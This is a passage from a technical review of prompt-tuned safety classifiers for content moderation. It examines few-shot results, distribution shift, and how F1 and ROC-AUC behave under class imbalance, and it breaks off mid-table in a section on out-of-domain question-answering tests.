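# How well prompt-tuned safety classifiers hold up on new domains, languages and annotation rules

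## What is a prompt-tuned safety classifier, and what is distribution shift?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as breaking or not breaking a content rule, such as a rule against hate speech. Websites use safety classifiers to find comments that a moderator should review, and AI companies use them to check what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. To make a prompt-tuned safety classifier, developers take a large language model and leave its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in pretraining, unchanged. They train only a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the text to be classified.

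Prompt tuning is attractive because it can work with little labelled data. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) reported strong results from as few as 80 labelled examples. But 80 examples usually come from one place, in one language, with labels from a small group of people who share a definition of harm. The classifier is then used on text that may differ in any of these respects. Researchers call a difference between the training data (the source) and the data in use (the target) a distribution shift.

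### Why labelled examples are scarce

Over the past decade, many sites relied on one general-purpose classifier. The best known is Perspective API, a Google service that returns a toxicity score for any comment. According to Mozes and colleagues, its most popular model was trained on hundreds of millions of annotations. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who need such tools for measurement. For chatbots, guard models now do a similar job. These are language models trained, usually on large datasets, to screen the inputs or outputs of another model. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a new safeguard classifier and compares it with six guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters,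 including LlamaGuard 4, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

A general classifier has a general rule built in, which may not be the rule a forum wants. Policies differ between forums and change over time, as when COVID-19 gave moderators a new subject. A forum with its own rule can accept the mismatch or train its own classifier. The usual way to train one is to retrain a model such as BERT (a Google language model from 2018), which Mozes and colleagues estimate takes thousands or millions of labelled texts. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) names the cost of collecting and labelling such data as a major obstacle to good toxicity classifiers.

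Mozes and colleagues estimate that a small organisation can realistically produce between tens of labelled examples and 2,000. A brand-new policy starts with none. Their own Neutral Responses dataset is very small by the standards of conventional training, but it still took the work of three experts. One expert wrote 150 questions and answers on 75 topics. All three then labelled every answer for three qualities one might want in a chatbot's answer to a divisive question, including neutrality, and the majority vote became the label.

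### How prompt tuning works

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed prompt tuning in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. A language model first splits its input into n tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding, a vector of e numbers, for each one. This produces a table with n rows and e columns. Prompt tuning adds p more rows, called a soft prompt, to the top, and the enlarged (p + n) × e table passes through the model's layers like any other input. Written instructions also add rows at the top, but each of those rows must be the embedding of a token in the model's vocabulary. The rows of a soft prompt can take any values, and training sets them.

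The model's output then has to become a verdict. For comments from a newspaper site, Mozes and colleagues add a question of the form "Is the text above hostile?" and look at the raw scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" as answers. A softmax turns the two raw scores, z_yes and z_no, into one number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With raw scores of 2.0 and 0.5, s comes to about 0.82. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.5, and flags everything above it.

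Training compares the output with the annotators' label. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label word. If the model gives probability only to "yes" and "no", the loss at s = 0.82 is about 0.2 when the annotators marked the comment hostile and about 1.7 when they did not. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each number would alter the loss, working back from the output through every layer to the top p rows of the input. The optimiser changes only those p × e values, in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of examples.

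Lester and colleagues tried starting the rows as random numbers, embeddings of common tokens, or embeddings of the class labels. The choice mattered for small versions of T5, Google's family of text-to-text models, but hardly at all for the 11-billion-parameter version, T5 XXL. Prompt length also mattered less for T5 XXL, which did well with a single row, while most other sizes needed more. Going beyond 20 rows brought only marginal gains at any size.

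Mozes and colleagues used soft prompts of ten vectors for most of their tasks and made 20 passes over the training set. After each pass they measured the loss on 500 further labelled examples, and they kept the version of the soft prompt with the lowest loss. A classifier described as trained on 80 examples therefore also relied on these 500, and a small forum would need to obtain them too or train without this check.

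Their larger model was PaLM 62B, a 2022 Google model whose embeddings have 8,192 dimensions. A soft prompt of ten vectors has 10 × 8,192 = 81,920 trained values, a little more than one for every million of the model's 62 billion fixed values. At two bytes per value, the soft prompt takes up about 164 kilobytes and the model about 124 gigabytes. Because the model's values stay fixed, one copy can serve many forums, each of which sends its own soft prompt along with the text.

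However, people cannot read the trained vectors, which, as He and colleagues put it, have a mathematical meaning but do not map onto real words. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens nearest to their trained vectors, they could interpret little beyond the class labels used to initialize some of the prompts. A moderator therefore has to test a soft prompt to find out whether it amounts to "no insults" or merely to "no swear words".

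Papers use the term "prompt tuning" in slightly different ways. He et al. include prefix tuning, a closely related method that adds trained vectors at every layer of the model rather than only at the input, and their formulas describe such a prefix. Their results are therefore good evidence about small learned prompts in general, but somewhat weaker evidence about the input-only method of 2021.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and in-context learning

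Full fine-tuning trains all the model's weights on the labelled examples, so the owner ends up with a separate copy of the model for every rule. With very little data, it is also prone to overfitting, which means that the model fits its training texts but does poorly on others. Mozes and colleagues noticed this problem with large models on small datasets.

LoRA sits in between. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, this makes 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,072 trained numbers. That is more than the ten-vector soft prompt has, and a large model contains many such matrices. LoRA and prompt tuning are both forms of parameter-efficient tuning, which trains a small share of a model's parameters, and both are in current use. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts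 for On Device Settings* (2026) lists both, but it uses soft prompts for a different purpose, to build the effect of a guard model into the chatbot itself, which avoids running a separate guard.

In-context learning involves no training. The user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, followed by the item to classify. Mozes and colleagues gave PaLM 62B at most 12 examples because 80 would not fit in its context window. Newer models accept far longer inputs, so this limit has loosened since 2023. They also found that results depended heavily on which examples they picked.

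### Three things that can shift

Let x stand for a text and y for its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting this text with this label. A distribution shift means that source and target have different joint distributions. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, start from the fact that any such distribution splits up in two equivalent ways:

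P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) describes which texts appear, and P(y) gives the share of harmful items. P(y|x) is the probability that a given text is labelled harmful, so it represents the labelling rule. P(x|y) describes what harmful and acceptable texts each look like.

A change in P(x) that leaves the rule unchanged is usually called covariate shift. For example, when Twitter raised its limit from 140 characters to 280 in 2017, posts got longer, but what counted as an insult stayed the same. A classifier that had learned the rule completely would be just as accurate after such a change. Real classifiers lose accuracy because their training data covers some kinds of text thinly or not at all, and a set of 80 examples leaves out most kinds. A classifier can learn a shortcut instead of the rule. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language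 models cope with unfamiliar data, mentions a well-known case in which toxicity classifiers gave high scores to the sentence "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" often occurs in toxic comments. This shortcut causes few errors on texts that resemble the training set, but many on a forum where gay men talk about their lives.

Prior probability shift is a change in P(y) while each class looks the same as before. For example, trolls might raid a forum for a weekend and raise the share of abusive posts from one in a hundred to one in five, while posting the same kind of abuse as before. Experimenters also create this shift on purpose. Mozes and colleagues drew training sets that were half harmful and half harmless, then tested some of their classifiers on the Unhealthy Comment Corpus, the newspaper comments mentioned above, where less than 10% of examples are harmful.

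Such a shift distorts the scores by an amount we can calculate exactly with Bayes' theorem. Take a wording that occurs four times as often among harmful texts as among harmless ones. If half of all texts are harmful, a text with this wording has an 80% chance of being harmful. If only a tenth are, the chance is about 31%, or odds of 4 to 9. A score of 0.8 that was correct on the source data is now far too high, and it puts the text on the wrong side of a 0.5 threshold. Strictly speaking, then, P(y|x) changes even though the annotation rule does not, a complication that González and colleagues discuss at some length.

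Concept shift occurs when people would give the same text a different label. HateXplain is a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network, labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. He et al. counted the first two groups as toxic, but a forum that bans hate speech and tolerates coarse language would label the merely offensive posts non-toxic. A better command of English would not help a classifier here, because nothing in the posts shows which rule the forum uses. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* argues that if an example has contradictory labels in the training and test data, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. For a classifier to follow the new rule, someone has to supply new labels or indicate the rule in the input.

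The field's terminology is inconsistent, and "label shift" is especially easy to misread. González and colleagues list it among the names for a change in P(y), while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it for a change in P(y|x).

Real changes of setting rarely involve only one kind of shift. A new group of annotators comes closest, because the texts can stay exactly the same while the annotation convention (the definition, instructions and habits by which annotators decide what counts as harmful) changes. Even then, a stricter group will also mark a larger share of the texts as harmful. A new harm category changes what the classifier has to detect, so P(y|x) changes by definition. P(y) almost always changes too, and so does P(x) if the new examples come from a different source.

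For a safety classifier, a new platform seems likely to change more than P(x), though researchers commonly treat it as a change in P(x) alone. Platforms attract different amounts of abuse and write their own rules, and the same phrase can mean different things on different platforms. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A new language changes nearly every x. The same review lists tests across languages among the cases where P(x) and P(y|x) can change together. This is probably the normal case for hate speech, because a dataset in another language tends to come with different annotators and often a different definition.

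### Precision, recall, F1 and ROC-AUC

Most results on prompt-tuned safety classifiers come as F1 or as ROC-AUC, and the two react very differently when harm becomes rarer. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the harmful class, which in counts comes to

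F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of harmful items flagged, FP the number of harmless items flagged and FN the number of harmful items missed. Harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves alone do not enter into it.

Consider a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, follow exactly this case through test sets of 10,000 items with less and less harm in them. The arithmetic goes like this:

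| Share harmful | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 0.471 | 0.593 |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 0.075 | 0.137 |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 999 of 9,990 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The classifier is equally good in every row. F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.59 between the first row and the second only because there are more harmless items to flag by mistake. The trivial baseline of flagging every item also changes, from an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are harmful to 0.18 when a tenth are.

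Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write precision as a function of the share of harmful items, π:

precision = recall · π / (recall · π + false-positive rate · (1 − π))

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on π, so measuring both on one test set is enough to calculate precision and F1 for any other share of harmful texts, as long as the texts within each class stay similar. Brabec and colleagues show that a change in π can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. For example, a second classifier that flags fewer texts might have 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. On balanced data, its F1 is lower than that of the classifier above, 0.74 to 0.84. When a tenth of the texts are harmful, its F1 is higher, 0.67 to 0.59.

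This matters when reading published results, because test sets differ so much in π. He et al. reduced their toxicity datasets so that half of each was toxic. Few live forums have that much toxic content, and an F1 score from a balanced test will overstate how well a classifier performs on a forum where harm is rare.

ROC-AUC is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If each harmless score occurs nine times, the harmful text scores higher in 45 of 54 pairs, and the ROC-AUC is still 0.83. Baygin and colleagues did this on a larger scale, repeating every harmless score 99 times, and got 0.866 before and after. The classifier in the table therefore has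 the same ROC-AUC in all four rows.

ROC-AUC therefore helps tell shifts apart. F1 can fall on a new dataset simply because harm is rarer there. Rarer harm alone doesn't lower ROC-AUC, so if ROC-AUC falls, either the texts or the labelling rule must have changed, unless the test set is so small that the drop is due to chance.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust ROC-AUC when harm is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots, the curves from which the measure is calculated, can mislead on unbalanced data because a low false-positive rate looks reassuring even when false alarms far outnumber correctly flagged posts. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues the opposite, counting independence from class balance as a strength because random guessing then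 scores 0.5 on every dataset. The second position is stronger for comparing a source with a target that has a different share of harm. But ROC-AUC doesn't show moderators how many of the posts they receive will be false alarms. At 1% harm, the classifier in the table would send them 1,070 posts, of which 990 are fine.

ROC-AUC also gives no information about where to set the threshold. Baygin and colleagues applied five thresholds, each chosen by a different rule, to the same set of scores. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and F1 from 0.52 to 0.74. On a new forum, a prompt-tuned classifier can still rank posts correctly but flag far too many of them at the old threshold.

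## How well do these classifiers work on data like their training data?

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on a new domain, we need to know how accurate it was on the old one. The most detailed measurements come from Mozes and colleagues, who trained soft prompts for T5 XXL and PaLM 62B on between 10 and 2,000 examples. They tested each soft prompt on unseen items from the dataset it was trained on, and averaged the results of three runs that used different random samples of training examples. Their main claim is that as few as 80 examples can give state-of-the-art performance. Their results support this on some tasks, but against fairly weak baselines.

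### Seven datasets, fifteen labels

Three of the datasets come from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), for which crowdworkers wrote messages that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a stranger. For ParlAI Single Standard, the workers only had to write something offensive. For ParlAI Single Adversarial, the offensive message also had to get past a BERT classifier, so they avoided swearing and used negation and figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass". In samples of 100 messages, 13% of the standard ones contained profanity and none of the adversarial ones did. In ParlAI Multi, whether a message is offensive depends on the conversation before it. For example, one speaker says that he cooks on occasion but prefers to read, and the other replies "reading the menu doesnt count".

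Each ParlAI dataset has 24,000 messages for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing, with nine harmless messages for every offensive one. The harmless ones come from ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between pairs of people getting to know each other.

Two more datasets come from Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), in which people tried to get a chatbot to say something offensive. Mozes and colleagues kept the last two utterances of each conversation for BAD-2 and the last four for BAD-4.

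The sixth dataset is the Unhealthy Comment Corpus, 44,355 comments on opinion articles in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. Annotators marked each comment as healthy or unhealthy and ticked any of six narrower attributes, such as hostile or sarcastic. They saw only the comment, not the article or the surrounding discussion, according to *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021). The seventh, Neutral Responses, has only 150 answers, each with three labels, so its training sets have at most 100 examples. Together, the seven datasets provide 15 labelling tasks, or "annotation schemes", each with its own soft prompts.

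### Results with 80 and 2,000 examples

The table shows F1 for the dialogue datasets and ROC-AUC for the other two. "In-context" is PaLM 62B with 6 or 12 labelled examples in its input, whichever did better on validation data. BERT was fully fine-tuned on all the training data.

| Task | In-context | T5 XXL, 80 | T5 XXL, 2,000 | PaLM, 80 | PaLM, 2,000 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialogue (F1)* | | | | | | |
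| ParlAI Single Standard | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ParlAI Single Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| ParlAI Multi | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| BAD-2 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 | – |
| BAD-4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 | – |
| *Comments (ROC-AUC)* | | | | | | |
| Antagonistic | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Condescending | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
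| Dismissive | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Generalization | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Hostile | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Sarcastic | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Unhealthy | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| *Neutral Responses (ROC-AUC)* | | | | | | |
| Multiple perspectives | 0.84 | 0.94 | – | 0.94 | – | – |
| Neutral | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 | – | – |
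| Well-explained | 0.87 | 0.76 | – | 0.88 | – | – |

With 2,000 examples, PaLM beats BERT on every task where both have a score. Ten examples are enough for PaLM to beat BERT on Generalization and Sarcastic, 80 on ParlAI Multi and 100 on ParlAI Single Standard. By 500 examples, PaLM beats BERT on at least six of the seven comment labels.

T5 XXL needs far more data. On ParlAI Single Adversarial, its F1 rises from 0.18 with 80 examples to 0.91 with 2,000, overtaking BERT at 500 examples and matching PaLM at 2,000. But on the multi-turn datasets it never matches in-context learning on PaLM, and on BAD-2 its F1 is lower with 2,000 examples than with 80.

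T5 XXL most likely learned almost nothing from 80 examples and flagged nearly every message. Its F1 scores on the three ParlAI datasets were 0.18, 0.18 and 0.19, and flagging every message would give 0.18 because a tenth of the messages are offensive. Its ROC-AUC on the comments fits this explanation, at 0.49 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Mozes and colleagues instead attribute the low F1 scores to a bias towards the majority class, but a classifier that called everything harmless would get an F1 of 0. They also call the scores worse than random, taking 0.50 as the F1 of a random classifier. That figure is right only for balanced data, and a coin flip would get about 0.17 on these test sets.

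### Does PaLM with 80 examples match the state of the art?

On the comment corpus, PaLM with 80 examples scores higher than BERT on three labels, the same on one and lower on three. It trails by 0.02 on Antagonistic, 0.08 on Dismissive and 0.06 on Unhealthy. The mean over the seven labels is 0.78 for PaLM and 0.76 for BERT. Mozes and colleagues fairly describe the results on this corpus as "comparable", but "state of the art" is too strong because PaLM scores lower than BERT on almost half the labels.

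Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, because the test set has only 96 comments labeled Generalization and 108 labeled Hostile. With 96 positive comments, a ROC-AUC of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.03, by a standard approximation. The standard error of the difference between two classifiers is usually smaller because both score the same comments, but a lead of 0.02 is still weak evidence that one classifier is better.

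Only Neutral Responses has scores above 0.9, on two of its three labels, although the paper's introduction claims a ROC-AUC above 0.9 in all the domains studied. The comment results with 2,000 examples range from 0.77 to 0.90, and the dialogue results are F1 scores rather than ROC-AUC.

BERT was also an easy baseline to beat on ParlAI Single Adversarial, because the test messages had fooled closely related BERT models and none were chosen to fool PaLM. Dinan and colleagues collected the messages in three rounds. In the first, workers had to fool a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. In the second and third, they had to fool both that classifier and a BERT model retrained on messages from the earlier rounds. The baseline in the table is the BERT model trained after the third round. Its F1 was 0.78 on first-round messages but 0.60 on third-round messages.

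BERT had advantages too. It had trained on about 115,000 Wikipedia comments in addition to the 24,000 messages, and Dinan and colleagues adjusted its decision threshold using validation data.

A classifier described in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) outperforms PaLM tuned on 80 examples, though it has 622 million parameters, about a hundredth of PaLM's size. It was trained on the Wikipedia comments and the ParlAI messages, and it reached an F1 of 0.95 on ParlAI Single Standard and 0.86 on ParlAI Single Adversarial. PaLM scores 0.87 and 0.77 with 80 examples. With 2,000, it matches the smaller classifier on Single Standard and beats it on Single Adversarial, at 0.91.

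Mozes and colleagues list no earlier result for BAD, but *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* reports several. A classifier trained on BAD and the other datasets scored 0.81, compared with 0.70 for PaLM trained on 2,000 BAD examples. Classifiers of the same type that were not trained on BAD scored about 0.61, roughly the same as PaLM trained on 80 BAD examples. These comparisons are approximate because the two teams may have cut the conversations at different points.

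### Comparison with in-context learning and Perspective API

A forum that already has access to a large model can paste a dozen examples into the input instead of tuning a prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it works almost as well on newspaper comments, where PaLM averaged 0.77 over the seven labels with in-context learning and 0.78 with a soft prompt trained on 80 examples. In-context learning was clearly better on Dismissive and Unhealthy, and slightly better on ParlAI Single Standard. Prompt tuning was better on the adversarial messages, the conversations and the neutrality labels, by up to 0.15. It can also use far more data than fits in PaLM's context window, and with 2,000 examples its average on the comments rises to 0.85.

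Mozes and colleagues also report beating widely used classifiers trained on tens of millions of annotations, though they tested only one, Perspective API. They tried eight of its scores, including toxicity, insult and threat, at ten thresholds each and kept whichever of the 80 combinations did best on the test set, a method that favors Perspective API. An appendix shows the results as lines on the plots for the dialogue datasets, without numbers. According to the accompanying text, PaLM overtook Perspective API on both BAD datasets with 50 examples.

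Perspective API had no training on these datasets, but every soft prompt did. The result shows that a few dozen labels from the target dataset can help more than a very large number from other sources, but not that the prompt-tuned classifier is better in general.

### How much labelling do 80 examples take?

The figure of 80 labels excludes the 500 validation examples used for the dialogue and comment tasks, which bring the total to 580. Neutral Responses has too few answers for a validation set of that size, and Mozes and colleagues trained for a fixed 1,000 steps instead. PaLM still scored 0.94, 0.96 and 0.88 there, so 80 labels can be enough on their own, at least when one person has written all the answers and at most 70 are left for testing.

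Balanced training sets also require more annotation work. Half of the 80 examples were harmful, but only 2.6% of the training comments in the newspaper corpus are hostile, so annotators would have to read about 1,500 comments to find 40 hostile ones. They would have to read about 1,900 to find 40 examples of Generalization, which occurs in 2.1% of the comments. Mozes and colleagues did not have to do this because the whole corpus already had labels.

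The largest training sets, with 2,000 examples, needed 1,000 positive examples to be balanced. The training portion of the corpus has only 923 hostile comments and 752 with the Generalization label, so the sets for those two labels must have repeated some comments or been less than half positive.

A forum could find harmful posts faster by searching for slurs or running an existing classifier, but it would mostly find the kinds of abuse those methods already cover. It could also ask moderators to make up examples, as the ParlAI crowdworkers did. Either way, the training set would differ from the posts the forum receives, so there would be a distribution shift from the start.

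### Model size and training time

Mozes and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning becomes much more useful as models grow, because PaLM did well with under 100 examples while T5 XXL often needed thousands. But they also trained the two models differently. For the dialogue and comment tasks, both models made 20 passes over the training data, but PaLM processed 4 examples per update and T5 XXL processed 32. With 80 examples, PaLM's soft prompt gets 400 updates, while T5 XXL's gets only about 50 and needs 2,000 examples to get 1,250.

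T5 XXL may therefore have failed with 80 examples partly because training stopped too early. On Neutral Responses, T5 XXL and PaLM both trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size, and T5 XXL matched PaLM on two of the three labels. Mozes and colleagues suggest that this task was easier or had better data, which could also be true. Fifty updates look very few next to the training curves of He and colleagues, where GPT-2 large's F1 on HateXplain was 0.60 after 200 steps, 0.71 after 800 and 0.73 after 2,000.

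Training time can't fully explain the difference between the models, because T5 XXL did badly on the two BAD datasets even with 2,000 examples and 1,250 updates. PaLM's size or its different pretraining probably helps with conversations. To separate these effects from that of training time, someone would have to train both models on 80 examples for the same number of updates.

### Smaller models on hate speech datasets

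He et al. used much smaller models, all with under a billion parameters. Of their paper's three tasks, they used the input-only form of prompt tuning for toxicity classification and prefix tuning for the other two. They trained on each of the five datasets in full, then on 500 random examples from each of four of them. The table gives F1 for two of their models and for Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.5 and whichever Perspective score worked best on each dataset.

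| Dataset | Full training set | Perspective API | T5-base, full | T5-base, 500 | T5-large, full | T5-large, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 12,578 | 0.703 | 0.731 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.655 |
| USElectionHate20 | 586 | 0.506 | 0.833 | – | 0.660 | – |
| HateCheck | 1,998 | 0.784 | 0.841 | 0.897 | 0.946 | 0.654 |
| SBIC | 93,346 | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.782 | 0.841 | 0.764 |
| MHS | 22,700 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.644 |

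With full training data, T5-base averages 0.805, compared with 0.690 for Perspective API, although Perspective API scores higher on MHS, a collection of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. With 500 training examples, T5-base scores higher than Perspective API on HateCheck and SBIC but lower on HateXplain and MHS.

He and colleagues call the 500-example results comparable to or better than the baselines, but some of them look better than they are because half of the items are toxic. Flagging everything would therefore give an F1 of 0.667. T5-base merely equals that score on HateXplain, and T5-large falls below it on three of the four datasets. A classifier with an F1 under 0.667 can still be useful, since F1 doesn't count the harmless posts it correctly leaves alone. Even so, these scores are far below PaLM's.

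Larger models did not always make better classifiers at this scale. T5-large has more than three times as many parameters as T5-base but did worse on all four datasets when trained on 500 examples. GPT-2 medium, trained on all of HateXplain, had an F1 of 0.016, so it caught hardly any toxic posts, while GPT-2 large reached 0.731. T5-base did better on HateCheck when trained on 500 examples for half as many steps than when trained on the full set. These swings suggest that the results depend a good deal on the particular run.

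Prompt tuning brought out abilities that the small models didn't show when given a written question. When He et al. asked the same models whether a text contained rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, T5-small averaged an F1 of 0.165. With a trained soft prompt, it averaged 0.766. On the election tweets, prompt tuning T5-small reached 71% accuracy within 6 minutes, while full fine-tuning reached 62% within 100 minutes. The test set has 118 tweets, so the difference is 11 tweets.

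The highest score in the table, T5-large's 0.946 on HateCheck, may be inflated. HateCheck is a suite of test sentences, many of them made from templates by swapping in the name of a different group. He and colleagues split it at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so many test sentences probably had near-copies in the training set.

### A contrary result from Soft Template Tuning

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *STT* that prompt tuning did much worse than full fine-tuning when data was very scarce. With five examples per class, prompt tuning RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) averaged 43.9 across nine tasks, while full fine-tuning averaged 53.2. The tasks included judging film reviews and sorting questions by type, but none involved safety. On one two-class set of film reviews, prompt tuning got 52%, barely better than guessing. Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting.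 Their own method, Soft Template Tuning, adds a written template to the soft prompt and averaged 48.9.

This seems to contradict the PaLM results, but both could be right because the experiments differ in many ways. PaLM is about 175 times the size of RoBERTa-large, and it had 40 training examples per class instead of five. Yu and colleagues also used a development set only as large as their training set, while Mozes and colleagues had 500 validation examples.

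The learning rate may matter most. Yu and colleagues trained for 500 steps at a rate of 0.00002, while Mozes and colleagues used 0.1, which is 5,000 times higher. With an optimiser such as Adam, each step moves a value by roughly the learning rate at most, so Yu and colleagues' 500 steps would move it by about 0.01 at most. Their soft prompt may hardly have changed. About 97% of the trained parameters in their version of prompt tuning were also in a classification layer on top of the model. Their result is a good reason not to expect much from small models trained on a handful of examples, but it is weak evidence against prompt tuning on large models.

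### Google's Gemma classifier

Google's tutorial *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024) applies the small-data approach of Mozes and colleagues to Gemma 2B, a small open model, using LoRA instead of prompt tuning. The data comes from ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech. Trained on 200 comments, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.80 and a ROC-AUC of 0.78. With 800 comments, it reached 0.84 and 0.88.

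The tutorial also lists results for different training lengths. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.81 with 200 comments, from 0.82 to 0.85 with 400, and from 0.84 to 0.88 with 800. F1 hardly improved between 200 and 400 comments, so the apparent benefit of the extra labels depends on the measure used.

Google describes the 200-comment result as slightly above the best on the public leaderboard in February 2024. However, its code labels a comment as hateful if the annotator score is at or above the dataset's median, which puts at least half of the comments in the hateful class however the annotators defined hate speech. A different cut-off would change both the labels and the F1, and the leaderboard comparison is fair only if other entries used the same one. The tutorial shows that a classifier of this type, which needs few resources, can work on a model that anyone can download. But the code fixes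 a single random seed and tests on only about 200 comments, so the tutorial gives little idea of how much the result would vary with another sample.

The models in these experiments date from 2019 to early 2024. A current model might need fewer than 80 examples, or do just as well with a written rule instead, but scores from PaLM and T5 can't show whether it would.

### Training and test data from the same source

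These experiments tested each soft prompt on items from its own dataset. In the ParlAI datasets, the training and test messages came from the same collection effort, under the same instructions, and the harmless ones were all small talk from ConvAI2. A classifier could label many of the harmless messages correctly by learning to recognise chat about hobbies, which would not help on a forum where harmless posts are about politics. In Neutral Responses, a single expert wrote all the answers, so a classifier could score better by learning that person's habits of phrasing.

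Mozes and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for each of the 15 annotation schemes, so their results show that prompt tuning can learn many different rules, but not what happens when a classifier trained on one rule has to apply another. The share of harmful items differed between the balanced training sets and most of the test sets, but the type of text and the annotation convention stayed the same.

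A classifier can score well on test messages from the dataset it was trained on and much worse on messages from a similar one. Dinan and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the standard messages, and its F1 fell from 0.88 on those to 0.42 on the adversarial ones. Both datasets had the same definition of an offensive message, the same source of harmless messages and the same share of offensive ones. Part of that drop was inevitable, because the workers had written the adversarial messages to fool BERT classifiers. Mozes and colleagues trained soft prompts on both datasets but don't report how a prompt trained on one scored on the other, so we can't tell whether PaLM's score of 0.95 on the standard messages would fall slightly or sharply on the adversarial ones.

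## Does freezing the language model protect against shift?

The BERT classifier whose F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.42 was fully fine-tuned. Lester et al. give a reason to expect a smaller drop from a prompt-tuned classifier. Full fine-tuning can overwrite anything a model learned in pretraining, including what it learned about kinds of text missing from the training set. Prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged, and the soft prompt only influences how the model processes each input. Lester et al. argue that this makes it harder to overfit by memorising particular words and chance correlations. They tested the idea on two tasks, neither involving safety.

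### Tests on question answering and paraphrases

For question answering, they trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of 87,599 questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on six other datasets without further training. F1 has a different meaning here. It measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

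| Test set | Domain | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (source) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
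| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

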